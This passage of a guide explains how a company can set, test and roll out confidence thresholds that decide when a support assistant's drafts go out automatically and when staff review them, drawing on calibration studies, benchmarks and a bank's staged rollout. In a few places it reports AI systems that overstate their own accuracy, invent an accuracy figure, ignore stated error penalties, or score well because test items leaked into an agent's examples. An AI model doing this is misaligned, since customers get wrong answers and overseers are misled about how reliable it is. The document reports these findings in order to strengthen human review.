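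DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A customer support assistant could likewise look well calibrated on average while underestimating its accuracy on parcel questions and overestimating it on refunds.

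They also tested whether instructions helped. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold should be 75%. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No costs, little or no extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

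Even the best combination made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the hint, it chose correctly about 84% of the time on the two tasks they checked, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

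A customer's email doesn't come with a reliable accuracy figure. If the company supplies one from its checked drafts, ordinary code can compare it with the threshold, so no training is necessary.

None of these tasks involved writing to customers. Each had two possible answers, fixed and known costs, and a recorded human choice that counted as correct. A support reply can be wrong in many ways, and the cost of an error varies by message. The experiments are still relevant because they isolate the decision about when to ask for help, and models often got it wrong even in this simple form.

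Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for declining. The models declined about as rarely at 100 points as at 0.1. When Wang and colleagues applied a threshold based on the penalty to the models' stated confidence, outside the model, all ten models in their table scored higher on a very hard exam. Their scores were still below zero, the score for declining every question.

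*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in older models. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models declined only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. When offered the same stakes as a gamble with no question to answer, they declined 93% to 99% of the time. So the models could usually weigh the stakes, but often failed to do so while working on a problem.

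More capable models don't reliably do better when errors are weighted by their cost. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer, and gave each question its own error cost. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. The error costs came mostly from AI judges, so small differences in overall score mean little, but the drop from 80% to 62% doesn't depend on those costs.

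The assistant therefore shouldn't make the final decision to send its own reply. Ordinary code should compare a tested score with the threshold for the topic. The assistant can still request human review even when the code would send the reply, because an unnecessary escalation costs $3 and a reviewer may catch something the score missed. It shouldn't be able to send a reply that the code has held for review.

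### Thresholds by topic

Error costs differ so much between topics that one threshold can't suit them all. This table shows the costs Singla proposes, counting one unnecessary handover to staff as 1. The last column shows the threshold calculated from those costs as 1 − *c*/*w*.

| Topic | Cost of an error | Accuracy Singla requires | 1 − *c*/*w* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening hours | 1 | 50% | 0% |
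| Order status | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| How-to questions | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| Shipping and returns policy | 8 | 89% | 88% |
| Billing | 12 | 92% | 92% |
| Refund eligibility | 25 | 96% | 96% |

Singla's figures match a different formula, *w*/(*w* + *c*), which counts a handover as a loss only if the draft was correct. In practice, staff also spend time on wrong drafts, usually more than on correct ones. The difference hardly matters when errors are serious, but when they are minor, Singla's formula holds back too many replies.

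A threshold of 0% for opening hours usually means that someone has left out part of the cost of an error. A customer who drives to a closed shop loses an afternoon. If the company values that loss at $20 and a review costs $3, the threshold is 85%.

The same costs can help a company decide which drafts to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error and also on how much harm it would do, whether review can fix it and how long the review takes. Reviewing a draft prevents an average loss of (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)*w*. If reviewers miss half the errors, that is $0.75 for a draft about opening hours with a 70% chance of being right and a $5 error, and $3 for a refund reply with a 99% chance of being right and a $600 error. The refund reply deserves attention first, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

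### Round numbers and accuracy targets

Many vendors offer a number instead of a formula. Twig's *How to Set a Confidence Threshold So AI Only Answers When Sure* recommends starting with a threshold of 85% to 90%, then using 80% to 85% for low-risk topics such as password resets and 92% to 95% for high-risk ones such as refunds and legal questions. It also allows for mandatory human approval on high-risk topics.

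Each of these thresholds implies a cost per error. If the score is calibrated, reviewers catch every error and a review costs $3, a threshold of 85% is right when an error costs $20. At 90%, the error would have to cost $30, and at 95%, $60. Twig's range for high-risk topics therefore implies that an error costs about $38 to $60, which is far too little for a mistaken legal commitment. A threshold of 80% implies a cost of $15, which seems high for a password link that the customer can request again.

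Twig acknowledges that many systems are poorly calibrated, which makes a recommended number even harder to use. A round number is an acceptable starting point while people still review the drafts, since it can't do harm then. Before autopilot goes live, a company should replace that number with a threshold based on its own accuracy and costs.

A fixed accuracy target, such as 95% of sent replies correct, is better than a fixed score because it is defined by results. It is easy to explain and to write into a contract, and nobody has to estimate what an error costs. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as sending as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate under a cap. The drawback, as in the example of 100 replies, is that strong replies can raise the average enough for weak ones to be sent too. Twig suggests considering a lower threshold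 when accuracy rises above 97%, which could let in such a weak group.

The company can avoid most of this problem by applying the accuracy target to the lowest-scoring band of replies it sends without review. Requiring 95% accuracy in that band means treating an error as 20 times as expensive as a review. The company should then check whether that ratio is roughly right for the topic.

Some teams set the threshold by how many drafts they can review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this approach for cases where the cost of referring a decision can't be specified precisely but the capacity to process referrals is limited. If staff can review 20 drafts out of every 100, they read the 20 with the lowest scores. This is risky because the other 80 go out however inaccurate they are.

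Lonkar combines these approaches. The company picks the threshold with the lowest expected cost, but considers only thresholds that keep each serious type of error under a cap and the number of reviews within the team's capacity. If no threshold meets all the conditions, it leaves autopilot off. This is a sensible design for customer support because the caps still protect customers if the company's cost estimates are too low.

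### Where the formula fails

The formula depends on the average cost of an error, which is hard to estimate when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose most wrong replies cost $60, but one in a thousand costs $100,000. These rare losses add $100 to the average and raise the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.98. A company that has examined 500 wrong replies has a 61% chance of having seen none of these losses, so it would probably set the threshold too low.

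An average also treats a small chance of ruin like any other expense. A business that couldn't survive a $1 million loss shouldn't accept a 1% chance of one, even though the expected cost is only $10,000. Topics with that kind of risk belong on the exclusion list, whatever the formula gives.

The formula can also leave out harm to customers. Suppose a wrong answer about returns costs the company $5 in extra staff time and costs the customer $60. The threshold is 0.40 if the company counts only its own loss and 0.95 if it counts both. Moffatt, for example, bore the cost of Air Canada's wrong answer until the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

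Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Performance Predictors* that a company's own costs can lead to a threshold far below 85% or 90%. Their system moderates online content, and they priced errors by the revenue lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, which gives a threshold of 36%. In practice they chose about 50%, using a formula that adds a cost for each missed error and subtracts one for each error caught, so it counts errors twice. Either threshold might suit a business that bears all the costs itself, but neither accounts for harm to anyone else.

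The extension for reviewers' misses can also lead to bad decisions. When reviewers check drafts against an out-of-date help article, *m* approaches 1 and the threshold falls below zero, so a company following the formula would send every draft without review. Reviewing those drafts wastes money, but so does sending them, so the company should hold them until someone corrects the article.

Often nobody has measured what errors cost. A company can get a first estimate by following up a sample of wrong replies and adding up the refunds, the extra staff time, the customers' losses and the business lost afterwards. If the teams can't agree on dollar amounts, Singla suggests rating severity from one to five. But Singla also puts the cost of a refund error at 25 times that of a handover, and a five-point scale can't express that ratio unless the company also decides what each step is worth.

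A rough range for the cost of an error is enough to begin with. If an error costs between $30 and $120 and a review costs $3, the threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.975. The company should start at the top of that range, because an unnecessary review wastes at most $3, while sending an unreviewed reply with a 91% chance of being right has an expected loss of $10.80 if an error actually costs $120.

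## Testing the threshold before switching autopilot on

A threshold calculated from costs works only if the company knows how often drafts with a given score are correct. The easiest way to find out is to run the assistant on messages that staff have already answered. Pangan's *A practical guide to setting confidence thresholds for AI responses* recommends this, and warns against trying a threshold on live customers and adjusting it when things go wrong. Pangan writes for eesel, which sells software for such tests, but the advice is sound. The software can immediately show how many past messages would have passed a threshold of 0.70, but somebody has to mark the replies to find out how many were right.

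The lamp shop could start by drawing past messages at random from each topic it wants to automate. It hides the staff replies from the assistant, which writes and scores a new draft for each message. Staff then mark every draft right or wrong against a written standard. The shop chooses a threshold using half of the marked drafts and checks it on the other half. If the threshold passes, the shop repeats the test on live messages in shadow mode.

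Hiding the human answer takes care, because many assistants search old tickets as well as help articles. If the assistant can find the original reply, it may copy it and do better on the test than it would with live customers. Professional testing has this problem too. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline*, which ranks AI agents on simulated airline support, removed one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained questions from the test.

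Order records cause a similar problem. A customer asked in March where her parcel was, and the shop's system now shows that it arrived on 14 March. A draft that gives her this date is true today, but the assistant could not have written it when she asked. The shop needs a copy of its records from the day she asked, or it should leave tracking questions for shadow mode.

### What to count as an error

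The written standard should count a draft as wrong if it states something false, makes a promise the shop doesn't allow, ignores something the customer asked or reported, or answers a message that a person should have handled. Staff should mark tone separately and note how serious each error is.

If the assistant takes actions, the standard also has to cover how it reached its answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test AI agents before deployment, in which a correct answer can count as a failure if the agent skipped a required check. For example, an assistant that grants a valid refund without looking up the order is right only by luck, because it would grant an invalid refund the same way.

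Staff edits are a poor substitute for marking each draft right or wrong. Suppose staff edit 30 of 100 drafts, 24 of them to change the greeting or tone and six to correct a fact. They send the other 70 unedited, and three of those contain an error they missed. Labelling the edited drafts wrong and the rest right gives an error rate of 30%, when the true rate is 9%. It also counts the three most dangerous drafts as correct. A threshold chosen from these labels would partly select for replies written in the style staff prefer.

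Edits are still useful if staff give the reason with one click, such as "wrong fact", "missing answer" or "style". The shop can then look at the factual corrections first, but it also has to check a random sample of the unedited drafts for errors that staff missed.

Markers can miss errors just as reviewers do. They should look up the rule before reading the draft and shouldn't see its confidence score. Two people should mark the same 50 drafts independently. If they often disagree, the standard is too vague. Planting a few known errors among the drafts shows how many the markers catch.

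### How past tickets mislead

The original human reply may be wrong, so using it as the answer key saves time but can distort the measured error rate. If staff are right 98% of the time, the assistant is right 97% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on about 95% of messages. The test would then show an error rate of 5% instead of 3%, because messages that staff got wrong and the assistant got right would count as assistant errors. The measured rate can also be too low. If staff and the assistant both relied on the same outdated article, their replies would match and a wrong answer would count as right.

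Policies also change, so markers should judge drafts by today's rules. If the shop shortened its returns period from 30 days to 21 last summer, a draft that says 21 days is correct even though it contradicts the replies staff sent last spring. Markers should drop any message that makes no sense under today's rules, such as a question about a discontinued loyalty scheme, and record how many they dropped.

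The shop should also include messages from its busy seasons, even if that means using older ones and checking them more carefully against the current rules. An archive from May contains few questions about Christmas delivery dates or the January sale.

### How many drafts are enough

Lijo calculates that after *n* correct replies in a row, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 correct replies in a row show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

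The limit rises quickly once errors appear. The table gives the exact limits for 300 replies, and the number of replies the shop would have needed to bring the limit down to 1% with the same number of errors.

| Errors in 300 replies | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit | Replies needed for a 1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 470 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 630 |
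| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 770 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 1,050 |

A shop that finds three errors in 300 might report an error rate of 1%, but the true rate could be more than twice as high. When markers find no errors in a sample, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.3% if they catch only three quarters of errors.

Only replies that score above the threshold count towards the 300. At 60% coverage, the shop has to generate 500 drafts to get that many. Each topic needs its own 300, so ten topics need about 3,000 clean replies. Marking them at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one person's work.

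Some topics can tolerate an error rate above 1%. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, sending is worthwhile above 95% accuracy, and about 60 error-free replies are enough to support that. If an error costs 200 times as much, the shop needs about 600. It should take most of these replies from just above the threshold, as Singla advises.

The more topics a shop tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. Suppose ten topics all have a true error rate of exactly 1%, and a topic passes the test for a rate below 1% if it produces 300 replies without an error. Each topic has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If only one topic passes, the shop should consider that it may have passed by luck.

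The formula also requires independent replies. Chatrath and colleagues warn against counting repeated runs on the same case, such as five drafts replying to one email, as new cases. They also recommend keeping cases from the same customer or account together in the statistics. If the website goes down and 80 customers write about it on the same afternoon, their messages are closer to one test than to 80.

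### Choosing a threshold and checking it

If the shop tries many thresholds and picks the one with the best result, some of that result will be luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true error rate of 5%, and the shop tests each on its own set of 100 replies. There is a 53% chance that at least one threshold shows no more than one error and so appears at least 99% accurate. Thresholds tested on the same drafts share most of their replies, so the effect is smaller, but the chosen threshold still tends to look better than it is.

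Checking the chosen threshold on drafts that weren't used to choose it removes this bias. In their main experiment, Chatrath and colleagues had 16 AI systems each answer 750 audit questions about patient records and state their confidence. For each system, the researchers chose a threshold on 375 questions and checked it, unchanged, on the other 375. Answers above the threshold stood, and the rest went to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. A threshold passed only if the lower 95% limit on the combined accuracy of the AI and the clinician reached the target.

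Of the thresholds chosen to just meet the target on the first half, only 46% passed on the second, compared with 95% of those chosen to exceed the target by five percentage points. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because a system can pass by sending almost everything to the clinician. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that worked for it required reviewing every answer.

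The lower limit on a system's accuracy matters more than the estimate, as GLM-5.2's result shows. At a target of 76%, it needed the least review of any system, 10.9% of cases, and its combined accuracy on the second half was 76.2%. But the lower limit was 72.5%, so it failed. To pass, it would have needed a larger margin and review of 32% of cases. Some of the passes also depended heavily on reviewers being accurate. GPT-5.6 Luna passed only if clinicians were right at least 89% of the time, which would be hard for reviewers like the doctors in Biro's experiment.

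The sales assistant in *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) slightly missed its error target when tested on new episodes. It decides whether to commit to a price quote, commit with conditions or hold back, and bases its confidence on the probabilities of those options. Liu and Du used 300 simulated sales episodes to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. They then tested it on 500 new episodes with 1,512 decisions. Fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% of the decisions to a manager, 19.5% went to the salesperson, and the assistant settled the other 38% automatically, getting 10.6% of those wrong.

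That is 61 errors in 574 decisions. A 10% error rate would have meant about 57, so chance could easily explain the difference. But a threshold that only just keeps errors within the limit on one set of data will often let through too many on the next. The upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate here is about 13%, and would be higher if the calculation allowed for several decisions coming from the same episode. Some errors were also unavoidable, because the right decision depended on the next day's costs. Liu and Du found that a simple pricing rule with no language model was right just as often on the same 574 decisions, and a support team should make the same kind of comparison.

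If a threshold fails on the second half of the data, the shop needs new drafts to test an adjusted threshold, because retesting on the same drafts would mean using both halves to choose the threshold.

### Methods that guarantee an error limit

A shop with few marked drafts may not want to set half of them aside. Learn then Test, a statistical method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, lets the shop compare many thresholds on the same data and still state a reliable limit on the error rate. For each threshold, the shop calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate equalled the limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and a threshold lets through 300 replies, one of them wrong. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of one error or none would be 1.7%, which is below 5%, so the threshold passes. With two errors, the chance would be 6% and the threshold would fail.

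With 101 thresholds, some bad ones could pass by luck, so the method has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 101, which means each threshold has to pass at about 0.05%. The limit on the error rate for a clean sample then rises from 3/*n* to 7.6/*n*, and the shop would need about 760 clean replies to show an error rate below 1%.

The other option is to fix the order of the tests in advance. The shop starts with a strict threshold, loosens it one step at a time, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because the shop can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it meets passes by luck. But a very strict threshold might send only 40 replies. Even if all 40 are correct, the upper limit on their error rate is 7%, so the procedure stops before it reaches a useful threshold.

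Zong and colleagues tried both approaches on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence in its answers to obscure factual questions. They used a fifth of the 14,267 questions to choose thresholds and the rest to test them. The table shows the simple correction's results, with ranges across three ways of prompting the model.

| Error limit | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
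| 10% | None | – |
| 20% | 16–25% | 13–17% |
| 30% | 43–44% | 24–25% |
| 40% | 58–61% | 34–35% |

The error rate stayed below the limit every time, usually by about five percentage points, but that margin would reduce the shop's coverage. At the 20% limit, testing in a fixed order from ten different starting points raised coverage slightly for two of the prompts but found no acceptable threshold for the third. Neither method found one at 10%. A support assistant should do better than GPT-5 mini did on trivia. If no threshold qualifies, that is a useful result, and the shop should keep autopilot off for that topic.

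Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee with less calculation. Let *n* be the number of marked drafts and *W*(τ) the number that a threshold τ would send and that are wrong. The shop picks the lowest threshold at which, for every threshold from there up,

$$\frac{W(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The chance that the next message gets a wrong automatic reply is then at most α. With 1,000 drafts and α at 2%, the shop can accept up to 19 wrong replies.

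This limit covers all messages, including those that go to staff. Nineteen errors are 3.8% of the automatic replies if the assistant sends 500 of the 1,000 drafts, but 19% if it sends only 100. A vendor that guarantees "no more than 2% errors" should say what the 2% is a share of. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can lead to a threshold with an error rate above the limit. Learn then Test limits the chance of that to 5%.

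Both methods assume that future messages resemble the marked ones. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of clearance questions wrong and 1% of everything else. If clearance questions make up 5% of the test, the overall error rate is just under 2%. If they rise to 30% of messages in the January sale, the error rate rises to 6.7%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Testing each topic separately solves this problem, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar questions, such as those about a new product, on which accuracy also fell in Alves and Vermeersch's test.

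The assumption also fails when the assistant changes. Chatrath and colleagues give a rule for which parts of the test to repeat. If only the costs or the target change, the company can recalculate the threshold from the same marked drafts. If the marking standard changes, it has to mark the saved drafts again. If the model, its tools or the kind of messages change, it has to run the whole test again. A company that buys its assistant should ask the vendor to announce model updates, or it won't know when its test no longer applies.

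### Shadow mode

Shadow mode can show whether the assistant reads today's order records correctly, copes with photographs of broken lamps, and keeps working during a rush, which past messages can't. The assistant works on the same live messages as staff, with the current articles and data. Staff shouldn't see its replies until they have answered, because they might copy them. Its access to the shop's systems needs to be read-only, so that a hidden test doesn't issue real refunds.

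The shop should keep the threshold it chose on past messages and grade a new random sample of the replies that would have gone out. It should also read some of the messages that passed the exclusion filter to see whether disputes or legal threats got through. If the error rate is clearly higher than on past tickets, something differs between the new sample and those tickets, and the shop needs to find it before going further.

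Common topics need only a few days of testing. Clearance returns, with 50 messages a week and 60% coverage, would need ten weeks. They can stay in draft mode during that time.

Shadow mode tests one reply at a time. Suppose the assistant would have asked the customer which lamp she meant, but the employee recognised it and answered straight away. Nobody can tell how the conversation would have gone if the assistant had asked. According to Chatrath and colleagues, saved results are enough to compare thresholds that apply to finished work, but if a decision changes what happens next, the company has to run or simulate the whole process.

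### Simulated customers

The best-known simulations are the tau-bench family, a set of public tests for customer service AI agents. A language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent talks to this customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the company's policy. *CAST* (2026) reports that the retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A later version adds phone support, where the simulated customer also has tools and the agent has to explain how to use them.

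According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain the required information, which a program checks by searching for particular pieces of text. An attempt could therefore still succeed if the agent made a false statement elsewhere in the conversation.

Because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time, tau-bench also measures pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

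$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 75% for one attempt but only 21% for four in a row.

Two assistants with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. One that always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%, while one with a 90% chance of completing each task has a pass^8 of 43%. The shop can exclude the task the first assistant fails, but it has to rely on the confidence score to catch the second assistant's failures because it can't predict them.

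The top published scores are high. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026 with 91.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second with 91.7%, a difference of less than one task out of 115. Only 44 of the 282 models in AnotherWrapper's index had a published score. Claude Opus 4.6 also leads LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* with 99.3%, but all 30 scores on that list come from the models' developers and nobody has verified them. In June, LLM Stats' *tau3 bench* listed four self-reported scores on the newer tau3-bench, the highest being 72.9% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

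These scores show that current models can follow a written policy and use a database through a whole conversation, at least in a tidy setting. They are a reasonable way to rule out a weak model, but a poor guide to how often an assistant would be wrong in one shop's inbox. Scores vary widely even by subject. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists one developer's own results as 76.7% for airline tasks, 69.9% for retail and 38.1% for banking.

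The tests have faults too. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of tau-bench, criticises the original for tasks that are impossible or have more than one right outcome, and for a way of combining scores that overestimates some models. Test policies are also tidier than real ones. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a related test in which AI systems build a support agent, checks its documents for consistency, but acknowledges that a real company's requirements may be unwritten or contradict each other. For example, the lamp shop's clearance rule might exist only in an old email from the manager.

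A task score also doesn't show how well a threshold would work. In Chatrath and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the same target, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones either. *Lost in Simulation* calls them "unreliable proxies" in its subtitle, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how they differ from people on 165 tau-bench tasks. To address this, the bank Nubank compares its simulations with real conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank uses simulation to decide which changes are worth making, then judges those changes by their results with real customers.

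The shop can use simulated customers to test conversations that are too rare or too risky to wait for. It could write 30 scripts from its own rules. In one, a customer might praise the assistant's arithmetic and then haggle for a discount. In another, she might mention a chargeback in her third message, and in a third, ask about a lamp and add that her husband has died. Running each script eight times would show which failures happen every time and which happen only occasionally. Success in these scripts is weak evidence because real customers will phrase things differently, but a failure is more informative. If the assistant invents a discount code in even one run out of eight, discounts should go on the exclusion list before autopilot goes live.

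## Widening, monitoring and switching off automatic sending

Even good test results can't fully predict what will happen once an assistant answers customers without review. A company can limit the damage by sending only a few replies automatically at first, checking those replies and keeping a quick way to return to draft mode. T-Tech, whose assistant works in a bank's support chat, has published a detailed account of a gradual rollout.

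### How T-Tech moved from drafts to automatic execution

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, by Borovkov and colleagues at T-Tech, describes an assistant that works in the same program that guides a bank's operators through set procedures. The assistant opens procedures, clicks buttons, fills in forms, writes to customers and closes chats.

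T-Tech first logged what operators saw on screen and what they did next, usually for about a week. It then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict the operator's next action. On past sessions, the model predicted the right type of action 79% of the time and the whole action, including details such as which button to click, 65% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models that T-Tech prompted without this training, scored 48% and 33%.

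In draft mode, the model proposed actions, and operators accepted or corrected them. The model could open a screen without approval because that changes nothing for the customer. Sending a message or ending the chat counted as a critical action and needed an operator's approval.

A second model, the critic, learned from the operators' decisions to estimate whether an operator would accept a proposed critical action. The critic answers "accept" or "reject", and the probability it gives to "accept" is the confidence score. In an offline test, its precision was 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for the first model's own confidence. T-Tech sets the threshold above the score at which the critic would answer "accept", so that operators would accept, for example, at least 90% of the actions that pass.

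During the confirmation period that followed, the software carried out any critical action that reached the threshold, but an operator checked each session before it closed and repaired any mistakes. T-Tech adjusted the threshold according to how often operators refused to close a session or had to correct something. The operator's check protects the customer's account better than it protects her from a wrong message, since she may have read the message before the operator sees it.

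In the last stage, the software could complete a session by itself if all its critical actions reached the threshold. T-Tech says a new process takes about two weeks to go from logging to selective automation.

### What T-Tech's results are worth

Operators accepted 85% to 92% of the clicks, chat closures and transfers the assistant proposed, but only 50.8% of the messages. It was therefore much better at following procedures than at writing to customers.

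T-Tech ran three experiments in which it randomly assigned customers to different ways of working. The table gives the average time operators spent per customer.

| Change | Before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From operators alone to automatic execution | 227 seconds | 139 seconds | 39% |
| From a scripted bot with operators to automatic execution | 125 seconds | 105 seconds | 16% |
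| From final confirmation to no confirmation | 188 seconds | 150 seconds | 20%, reported as 25% |

In automation mode, the software completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Trained evaluators scored random samples of chats from 0 to 100 for correctness and found no significant change in any of the three experiments.

That is reassuring about ordinary quality but less so about rare, serious errors. T-Tech sampled 400 chats a day for each group of issues, enough to estimate the average score to within about three points. If a serious error reduces a chat's score from 90 to 0, doubling such errors from 1% to 2% of chats would lower the average by only 0.9 points.

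Borovkov and colleagues report a 25% gain from dropping the final confirmation, but T-Tech's own averages give a saving of 20%. The 37.5 seconds saved is 20% of the original 187.7 seconds and 25% of the later 150.1, so they may have divided by the wrong number. Their confidence interval, 23% to 28%, also excludes 20%. A company deciding whether to keep a final check should plan on a 20% saving.

It is also unclear whether T-Tech lets the assistant send messages without approval. According to the paper's ethics statement, high-risk actions "such as sending messages" require explicit human approval. But the description of the method includes messages among the critical actions that the software executes automatically above the threshold. The 45% of sessions completed without an operator are more consistent with the description of the method, but they don't prove it. The experiments are good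 evidence for automating routine steps, but weaker evidence for sending replies without human review.

T-Tech also had annotators read samples of the 9,370 proposals that operators rejected over four days of draft mode, and scaled up the results. It estimated that about 43% were the model's mistakes. Another 37.2% were acceptable, but operators rejected them out of preference or to take an optional step, such as softening the wording or opening another tab to double-check. If the same share applies to messages alone, about 69% of the proposed messages were acceptable. A critic trained on these decisions learns the operators' habits along with their corrections, so Borovkov and colleagues suggest replacing the choice between "accept" and "reject" with finer grades.

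### Adding one topic at a time

The lamp shop could start with questions about late parcels. They are common, so the shop soon has enough replies to judge, and a wrong tracking status usually does little harm. Suppose 1,000 such questions arrive each week and 600 of the drafts reach the threshold. If the shop will accept an error rate of up to 2%, it might use these stages:

| Stage | Automatic replies about parcels | Replies checked | Condition for moving on |
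| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 per working day | All | 250 checked, at most one wrong and none seriously wrong |
| 2 | 75 per working day | 25 per working day, chosen at random | Another 250 checked with the same result, and no rise in repeat contacts |
| 3 | No cap | 100 per week, chosen at random | The next topic can begin at stage 1 |

One error in 250 is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.9%, just within the limit. The shop should write the conditions down before the first reply goes out, because it is easy to excuse a second error once everyone wants to move on. If a stage fails, the shop should fix the cause and restart the count. Freshdesk suggests raising its daily limit in similar steps, from 10–25 conversations to 100–300, and then removing it.

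The shop can also use the cap to run an experiment, as T-Tech did. It picks customers at random for automatic replies, keeps the others in draft mode, and compares how many in each group write again. If about 30% of customers normally write again, a shop with 250 customers in each group can distinguish a difference from chance only if it is about eight percentage points or more. A small shop can therefore detect a large decline in reply quality this way, but not a slight one.

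One named person, such as the head of support, should decide when to move to the next stage. Her bonus shouldn't depend on coverage. Anyone on shift should be able to return a topic to draft mode, but only she or her deputy should be able to switch automatic sending back on. A mistaken restart is worse than a mistaken stop because it sends wrong replies to customers, rather than just taking up some staff time.

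Lowering the threshold or letting the assistant issue refunds also widens automatic sending, so each change needs to go through the same stages as a new topic. The shop should make one such change at a time, or it won't know which one caused a problem. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bank Nubank makes this easier by giving the assistant's instructions, procedures, reply templates and tool descriptions separate version numbers. Nubank puts a new version into an experiment with real customers only after it passes tests on saved or simulated conversations. The product guide from Conduit, which sells AI agents for customer inboxes, recommends limiting an agent's tools to those its job requires and reviewing its activity after each published change.

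Some topics will never leave draft mode. T-Tech trains a separate model and critic for each group of related issues, and keeps small groups in draft mode until it has enough operator decisions to train a reliable critic.

### Checking the replies that went out

Staff need to check the highest-scoring replies as well as those that only just reached the threshold. Replies near the threshold are the most likely to be wrong, but a high-scoring reply can also be wrong if it relies on an out-of-date help article.

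Suppose the shop sends 3,000 automatic replies a week, 500 of them in the band just above the threshold. Staff check 100 from that band and find six wrong, then check 100 of the other 2,500 and find one wrong. Seven errors in 200 replies looks like an error rate of 3.5%, but the sample contains far too many low-scoring replies. To correct for this, the shop weights each band's error rate *e* by the number of replies *N* in it:

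$$\text{error rate} = \frac{N_{\text{low}}\,e_{\text{low}} + N_{\text{high}}\,e_{\text{high}}}{N_{\text{low}} + N_{\text{high}}} = \frac{500 \times 0.06 + 2{,}500 \times 0.01}{3{,}000} \approx 1.8\%.$$

On these figures, the shop sends about 55 wrong replies a week, and 25 of them have high scores. If staff had checked only the low band, they would have missed nearly half of the wrong replies.

The sample should also include every topic. If 30 of the 3,000 replies concern clearance returns and all 30 are wrong, a random check of 50 replies has only a 40% chance of including one. If staff check five replies on each topic every week, they will find the error in the first week.

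A language model can do part of the marking. NatWest, a British bank, built an assistant that questions customers who report fraud and passes them to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's yes-or-no ratings with those of the bank's experts. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on factual accuracy, relevance, compliance and the closing summary, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and the customer's likely frustration, where random answers would agree 50% of the time. The shop could let a model check every reply for wrong prices and dates, but people should judge whether the replies are kind.

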